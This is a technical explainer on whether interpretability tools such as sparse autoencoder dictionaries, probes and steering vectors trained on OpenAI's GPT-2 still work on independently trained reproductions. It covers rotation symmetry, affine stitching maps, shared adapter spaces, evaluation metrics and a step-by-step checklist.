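A tool can be valid in one of these senses but not in another. The claim about weekdays may be true of a reproduction even if the original dictionary produces nonsense on it, and a converted probe may detect weekdays accurately in a reproduction that does not use that information.

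### Why an unchanged tool should fail

Shuffling the coordinates, as in the earlier example, is one of many changes that don't affect GPT-2's output. Most of the others are rotations, which mix all the coordinates together.

The argument starts with LayerNorm, the rescaling step written as LN in the equations for a GPT-2 layer. For a vector x it computes:

n(x) = (x − mean(x)·**1**) / sd(x)

LN(x) = g ⊙ n(x) + c

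Here **1** is a vector of 768 ones, mean(x) and sd(x) are the mean and standard deviation of x's coordinates, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training sets the gains g and the constants c. The result always goes into a weight matrix W with a bias b, so the gains and constants can be folded into that matrix and bias:

W·LN(x) + b = [W·diag(g)]·n(x) + [W·c + b]

After folding, the normalisation contains no learned numbers. Now let R be any rotation that leaves the all-ones vector fixed. Rotating x then changes neither its mean nor its standard deviation, so n(Rx) = R·n(x). To rotate the whole model:

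1. Apply R to everything that writes to the residual stream, namely the token and position vectors and the outputs of every attention block and MLP. The stream is now Rx instead of x at every layer.
2. Multiply every folded matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ, which undoes R.
3. Each reader then computes W·diag(g)·Rᵀ·R·n(x), which equals W·diag(g)·n(x), exactly as before.

The rotated model makes the same predictions on every text. R has to leave the all-ones vector fixed because subtracting the mean treats that direction differently from all others, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This still leaves 293,761 independent angles to choose. The restriction disappears if the mean is first removed from everything written to the stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses this fact to compress models.

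If a reproduction had learned exactly GPT-2's features but in randomly rotated coordinates, the cosine between an original dictionary direction and the reproduction's direction for the same feature would be random. In 768 dimensions, it would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√768, or about 0.036. The dictionary entry for days of the week would typically pick up about 1/28 of its usual signal, with a random sign, along with similar amounts of other features. Searching all 24,576 entries of one of Bloom's dictionaries for the closest direction wouldn't help much, because the best of that many random cosines is only about 0.15.

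An unchanged dictionary from one model would also fail on another if both had been trained on WebText itself from different random weights, because the text does not determine which direction represents a concept such as Tuesday. Its failure on an OpenWebText or FineWeb model is therefore no evidence that the training text mattered.

However, training does not treat all rotations equally. Adam, the usual optimiser for these models, scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Rotating the coordinates changes those sizes, so Adam can favour some axes over others. LayerNorm's gains also act on single coordinates. Folding the final gains into the output table makes it differ from the input table, so GPT-2's usual format, which uses one table for both, can't store most rotated versions. The rotation between two trained models may therefore not be completely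 random. An unchanged tool would still fail, because even if training tended to align features with single axes, a given feature could end up on a different axis in each model.

Experiments on averaging weights give some support to this account. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a bad model. If the networks differ mainly in their coordinates and the order of their neurons and heads, the average should work once those have been aligned. The test measures the barrier, which is how far the loss of a weighted average of the models rises above the same weighted average of their losses:

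barrier = loss(λA + (1 − λ)B) − [λ·loss(A) + (1 − λ)·loss(B)]

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) found low loss barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models after aligning them by rotating the residual stream and reordering neurons and heads. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) adjusted both models instead of one and reached barriers near zero for 160-million-parameter language models on WikiText. Small barriers remained for models with billions of parameters.

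These results suggest that separately trained models share much of their structure. They aren't direct evidence about dictionaries, because a dictionary works on another model only if the individual directions match, whereas both methods can adjust the alignment specifically to lower the averaged model's loss.

### Models that start from the original weights

Fine-tuning probably preserves most of the original coordinates, so an unchanged dictionary may work on a model fine-tuned from OpenAI's weights. How well it works depends on the model, according to the summary of earlier work in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025).

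How well a dictionary works on a fine-tuned version of its model can vary widely. Replacing Mistral-7B's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions adds 0.15 nats to the model's loss, and the same dictionary adds 0.16 nats on a version fine-tuned for mathematics. A dictionary for Gemma-2B adds 0.51 nats on its own model but 4.21 on a version fine-tuned for Python code. This difference was partly predictable from the activations, whose average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned model was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The Python model had also gone through an extra stage of training, because its makers started from Gemma's instruction-tuned version.

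In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and their chat versions. They trained dictionaries with 65,536 entries on the base models, using 2 billion tokens of general text. Switching from general text to chats raised the dictionaries' unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

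Some entries changed roles even though reconstruction stayed good. Galichin and colleagues examined the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. On those tokens, the two models' active entries overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets. In Gemma-2-2B, they also picked the 64 entries that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in each model. Only five entries were on both lists. A dictionary's directions can thus remain useful while some of its labels become wrong, so anyone using an old dictionary on a fine-tuned GPT-2 should check the labels as well as the reconstruction.

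Compression also preserves coordinates. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) set half the weights in the attention blocks and MLPs of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B to zero. They removed the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size. The original dictionaries worked only slightly worse on the pruned models than dictionaries trained on those models. For GPT-2, they measured only reconstruction error, which doesn't show whether each entry kept its meaning.

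Pruning half of GPT-2's weights is a drastic change, but it damages a dictionary's performance far less than retraining the model from a new random seed probably would. A tool's success on a model mostly reflects where that model's weights came from, and is weak evidence of how similar the models are in other ways.

### Affine maps between models

For a model trained from scratch, the coordinates have to be converted. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen et al., NeurIPS 2025) does this with model stitching, which runs a text through the first part of one model, converts the activations, and runs them through the rest of the other.

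Let x be the original model's activation vector at a token and y the other model's at the same token. Stitching fits two affine maps:

x ≈ My + m

y ≈ Nx + n

Chen and colleagues fitted both maps at once by minimising the squared error of each, plus a penalty that pushes each map to undo the other. They used the first 180,000 OpenWebText samples, with up to 512 tokens per sample for GPT-2 and Pythia and 128 for Gemma. For each pair of models, they fixed a layer of the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger one whose activations correlated best with that layer's.

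The table gives the resulting losses on OpenWebText.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Activations convert best between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Starting in small and finishing in medium gives a loss of 3.08, almost the same as running small alone. The later layers of medium can therefore use small's activations, although they don't improve on small's loss. Starting in medium and finishing in small gives a loss of 3.35, which is worse than either model alone, even though the better model does the first part of the computation.

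Each of the three pairs comes from a single model family, which Chen and colleagues treat as trained on the same data. OpenAI trained both GPT-2 models on WebText. The experiments varied model size and starting weights but not the training data. They show that affine maps can connect separately trained GPT-2 models, but not whether a map would work as well between OpenAI's weights and a model trained on FineWeb.

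#### Moving a dictionary

Once the maps exist, nobody has to convert the activations separately each time. Substituting My + m for x in the dictionary's equations gives:

z = ReLU(A(My + m) + a) = ReLU((AM)y + (Am + a))

ŷ = N(Dz + d) + n = (ND)z + (Nd + n)

This is an ordinary dictionary for the other model, with encoder AM and decoder ND. Each entry keeps its number, so its old label can be tested in the new model. The Chen team moved dictionaries from the smaller model to the larger one in this way, without further training:

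| Dictionary moved | Unexplained variance before | After | Added loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to 160m | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The moved GPT-2 dictionary is a poor substitute for one trained on GPT-2 medium. It adds 0.96 nats of loss, more than three times the difference between the two models' own losses.

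According to the paper, this is partly because the moved directions can fill at most 768 of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions. A reproduction of GPT-2 small also has 768 dimensions, so this limit wouldn't apply to it. But the limit can't be the main problem, because when medium's activations were converted to small's 768 dimensions and back without a dictionary in between, the loss rose by only 0.04 nats, from 2.77 to 2.81. Most of the damage must come from using small's dictionary on activations that only roughly match small's. The same could happen with a reproduction of equal width.

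Moved dictionaries are more useful as a starting point for training. For Pythia-160m, training from the moved dictionary reached about 90% of variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than training from random weights. Fitting the maps took about 1% as much computation as training a dictionary from scratch.

OpenAI's later dictionaries normalise each activation vector before encoding it. The substitution above doesn't apply to them directly, because it requires every step before the encoder to be affine. Chen and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 dictionaries for this reason. A user could still convert each activation first and then run OpenAI's dictionary unchanged, including the normalisation.

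#### Moving probes and steering vectors

Converting a probe requires only one of the two maps, x ≈ My + m, which takes the reproduction's activations y to the original model's activations x. If the original probe is σ(w·x + b), the converted one is σ((Mᵀw)·y + w·m + b).

In tests on eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70m's full activation vectors was about as accurate on converted activations from Pythia-160m as a probe trained on Pythia-160m directly. Without retraining, probes that used just 1 to 50 dictionary entries did better than probes on random entries for most datasets in both Pythia and GPT-2, but not for those on program code and language identification. Retraining the probes on the same transferred entries fixed this, so the entries still carried the information but the probes needed different weights.

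A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its output. Chen and colleagues made vectors that switch Gemma's answers from English to another European language, then moved them between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows how often the models answered 163 English prompts in the target language.

| Target language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
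|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Moved vectors for German work almost as well as the model's own, but the one for Greek nearly fails in the 9B model. For French, the moved vector works much better than the 9B model's own, so the model's own vector isn't always a good standard. Vectors tended to move better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the text used to fit the maps.

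A likely reason is that a map is fitted to minimise average error, and errors on a direction that is rarely active in the fitting text add little to that average. This could also explain the trouble with code, which is probably scarce in OpenWebText too. Chen and colleagues suspected a similar cause when vectors for following formatting instructions transferred poorly, since the fitting text had none of the special tokens that mark chat turns.

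#### Which features moved badly

To compare kinds of features, the paper separated structural entries from semantic ones. A language model rewrote each sentence five times, keeping the grammatical structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". An entry counted as structural if it was active somewhere in the original and all five rewrites, as one for the last comma in a list would be, and as semantic if it was active in only some of these versions, as one for food would be.

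To measure how well each entry transferred, Chen and colleagues multiplied its activity by its direct effect on the score of the token that came next. They calculated this product in both models and correlated the results across tokens. In the GPT-2 pair, structural entries transferred fairly consistently. Semantic entries tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

This pattern probably matters for reproductions, because the corpora differ most in subject matter. The average over all entries could be fairly good even if the entries for a particular subject fail completely. However, the classification is rough, because it depends on how well the language model preserved each sentence's structure.

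Some entries with a known function also kept it. Two entries in GPT-2 small's dictionary behaved like the entropy neurons found by Gurnee and colleagues, and kept those properties after the move to GPT-2 medium. Another entry switched an attention head off, like some of the other neurons Gurnee and colleagues found. After the move, it did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also appeared to switch attention on elsewhere.

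### One shared space for several models

The best evidence that tools can move between models with different training data comes from *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026). They connected models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters from five developers (Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo 2). Each model has its own linear adapters, which convert its activations into a shared space of 3,072 dimensions and back. Two small non-linear networks, used by all the models, sit between the adapters and the shared space.

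Kim and colleagues trained the system on the first four models and froze it, then added OLMo by training only its adapters. The text was about 84% OpenWebText. Because the models have different tokenizers, the team could compare activations only where all the tokenizers had a token boundary. Faithful GPT-2 reproductions use OpenAI's tokenizer, so every token would provide a matched pair.

Linear probes transferred well between models. The team trained one probe per topic on shared activations from the first four models, for nine topics such as refusal, mathematics and sentiment. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The average was 0.966 on the four models, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each. On OLMo, without retraining, it was 0.959. But the bias probe scored only 0.853 on OLMo,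 compared with at least 0.956 on each of the other models.

The team also trained a dictionary in the shared space, with 32 of its 32,768 entries active at a time. When two models were given the same text, typically about 24 of their 32 active entries were the same. Because the dictionary was newly trained, this experiment shows that the models can share a dictionary, but not that a dictionary made for one model works on the others.

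Its effect on predictions depends on how it is reported. By one measure, the shared dictionary retained 94% to 99% of the usefulness of dictionaries trained separately for each model:

| Model | Added loss, shared dictionary | Added loss, model's own dictionary | Usefulness retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.268 | 0.090 | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 | 0.349 | 0.061 | 95.7% |
| SmolLM2 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 96.8% |
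| Falcon3 | 0.189 | 0.082 | 98.8% |
| OLMo | 0.398 | 0.128 | 93.8% |

The percentages look good because a dictionary scores 0% when it adds as much loss as setting the activations to zero, which is between 4.5 and 8.7 nats. Measured in nats, the shared dictionary adds two to six times as much loss as the model's own dictionary.

In an experiment closer to reusing an existing tool, Kim and colleagues took a network that describes the activations of Qwen2.5-7B in words and gave it converted activations from other models. A classifier then labelled each description with one of the nine topics. It was right 95% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, 88% to 94% for the first four models and 85% for OLMo. Almost all of OLMo's shortfall came from sentiment, where the classifier recognised 6% of the examples, compared with at least 86% for every other topic.

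Kim and colleagues used only models that had passed a compatibility test. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama, then checked whether a converted activation was closer to the activation for the same text than to 4,095 others. The four models they kept besides Llama succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. Five others, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, succeeded less than 5% of the time. The results therefore show what is possible for compatible models, but they may not hold for an arbitrary pair.

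Passing that test doesn't mean the conversion is accurate, either. For the models that passed, the linear maps explained only 35% to 44% of the variance. A conversion can be accurate enough to recognise a text among thousands but too inaccurate to use with a dictionary.

Other groups have moved probes and safety interventions between pairs of models, but Kim and colleagues cite reports that some pairs are hard to align. Kim and colleagues also cite a negative result by Zhang and Xin for Pythia models as evidence that a model can't always use converted activations, even when they look geometrically similar to its own. A reproduction with GPT-2's architecture and tokenizer should be easier than most of these pairs, but no published study seems to have moved a tool from OpenAI's weights to a reproduction trained on OpenWebText or FineWeb.

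### Checks on a moved tool

Three measurements cover most of what a user needs to know. Each can look good while the others look bad.

Unexplained variance measures how well a dictionary rebuilds the activations. With ȳ for the average activation:

unexplained variance = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the dictionary does no better than always giving the average. A badly matched dictionary can score well above 1. The Gemma dictionary described earlier scored about 11 on the model fine-tuned for Python.

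A few tokens can dominate this measure. Transformers often produce extremely large activations at the first token of a text, and sometimes at line breaks. In tests on base and chat models, fewer than 1% of tokens caused severe reconstruction errors. It's worth reporting the result with and without such tokens.

The basic check for a probe is its accuracy on text that was not used to train it or fit the map, ideally from different sources. A quotation-mark probe that works on news could fail on novels, where quotations can run over several paragraphs. Comparing the transferred probe's accuracy on the reproduction with the original probe's accuracy on the original model, using the same text, shows how much accuracy was lost in the transfer.

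Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with dictionary) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a reproduction has a normal loss of 3.3. Setting its activations to zero at one layer raises the loss to 10.8, about the same as guessing uniformly. With the dictionary's reconstructions, the loss is 3.5:

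(10.8 − 3.5) / (10.8 − 3.3) = 7.3 / 7.5 = 97%

The dictionary has still added 0.2 nats to the loss, about 70% of the gap between the original GPT-2 small (3.12) and medium (2.84) in Karpathy's OpenWebText measurements.

The percentage is high because the baseline, setting activations to zero, greatly increases the loss. With the same formula and zero-activation loss, the dictionary that Chen and colleagues moved to GPT-2 medium would recover 88%, even though it adds 0.96 nats of loss. Added loss in nats is easier to interpret, especially next to the added loss of a dictionary trained on the reproduction itself.

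Even a small added loss can matter. Chen, Engels and Tegmark cite an OpenAI result in which inserting a dictionary into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of the computation. They reduced this kind of added loss by 30% to 55% by fine-tuning the model around a fixed dictionary. Fine-tuning wouldn't be suitable for comparing GPT-2 with a reproduction, because it changes the model under study.

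### Steps for a user of a reproduction

1. Confirm where the weights came from. A model card may not say whether training started from OpenAI's weights, but the token tables can settle it. Compare the vector for each of the 50,257 tokens with the vector for the same token in OpenAI's model, ignoring any padding rows. Cosines close to 1 mean that the model was almost certainly fine-tuned from the original, so the unchanged tool is worth trying. Cosines close to 0 point to separate training.

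2. Fit an affine map on text that neither model was trained on, as far as anyone can tell, and keep some of it aside for the checks. With equal widths, the map from the reproduction to the original has 590,592 numbers to fit. OLMo's adapters needed only about 10,000 matched positions for nearly their best retrieval score, but a dictionary needs a more accurate conversion, so millions of tokens would be safer. For Stanford's models, the option that scales attention scores must be switched on first, or the activations will be wrong.

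3. Compare the result with a second seed. For example, a user could move a tool from the original weights to Stanford's Alias, and another tool of the same kind from Battlestar to Alias. Alias and Battlestar were both trained on OpenWebText. If both tools lose about the same amount, the difference between WebText and OpenWebText has probably done little harm. If only the original's tool does badly, the cause could be the text, the length of training or Stanford's changes to attention. The dictionaries also vary with their own seeds, so several of each would make the comparison more reliable.

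4. Run a random control. Fit a map from a GPT-2 with random weights and test the tool on that too. Even an untrained network carries information about the current token in its residual stream, so a converted entry for the word "Tuesday" might work there. If it does, its success on the reproduction is no evidence of a learned feature. A stricter control would use entries that depend on context, such as one that is active on "May" as a month but not as a verb.

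5. Check individual entries as well as averages. Run the same text through both models and correlate each moved entry's activity in the reproduction with its activity in the original. Entries with low correlations shouldn't keep their old labels.

6. Test rare and corpus-specific features separately. The footer entry may never be active on the text used to fit the map, in which case the map contains almost no information about its direction. The test text needs many copies of the footer, along with the same words in other sentences. If the moved entry fails, train a probe directly on the reproduction to separate the two. If the probe succeeds, the reproduction does represent the difference and the conversion may be at fault. If even a well-trained probe fails, the reproduction may not represent the footer in a simple way.

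7. Look for features that only the reproduction has. A moved dictionary contains only entries learned from the original weights, so it can't have a proper entry for Covid-19, even if a FineWeb model has a clear feature for it. Reconstruction errors that are unusually large on texts about the pandemic would be a sign of something missing.

8. Retrain if the checks fail. For a probe, this usually means collecting new activations for the same labelled examples. A new dictionary can start from the moved one, which saves computation and may preserve some of the old numbering. But that starting point also pulls the new entries towards the old ones. To test whether the reproduction has learned the same features by itself, train its dictionary from random weights and match the entries by their activity.
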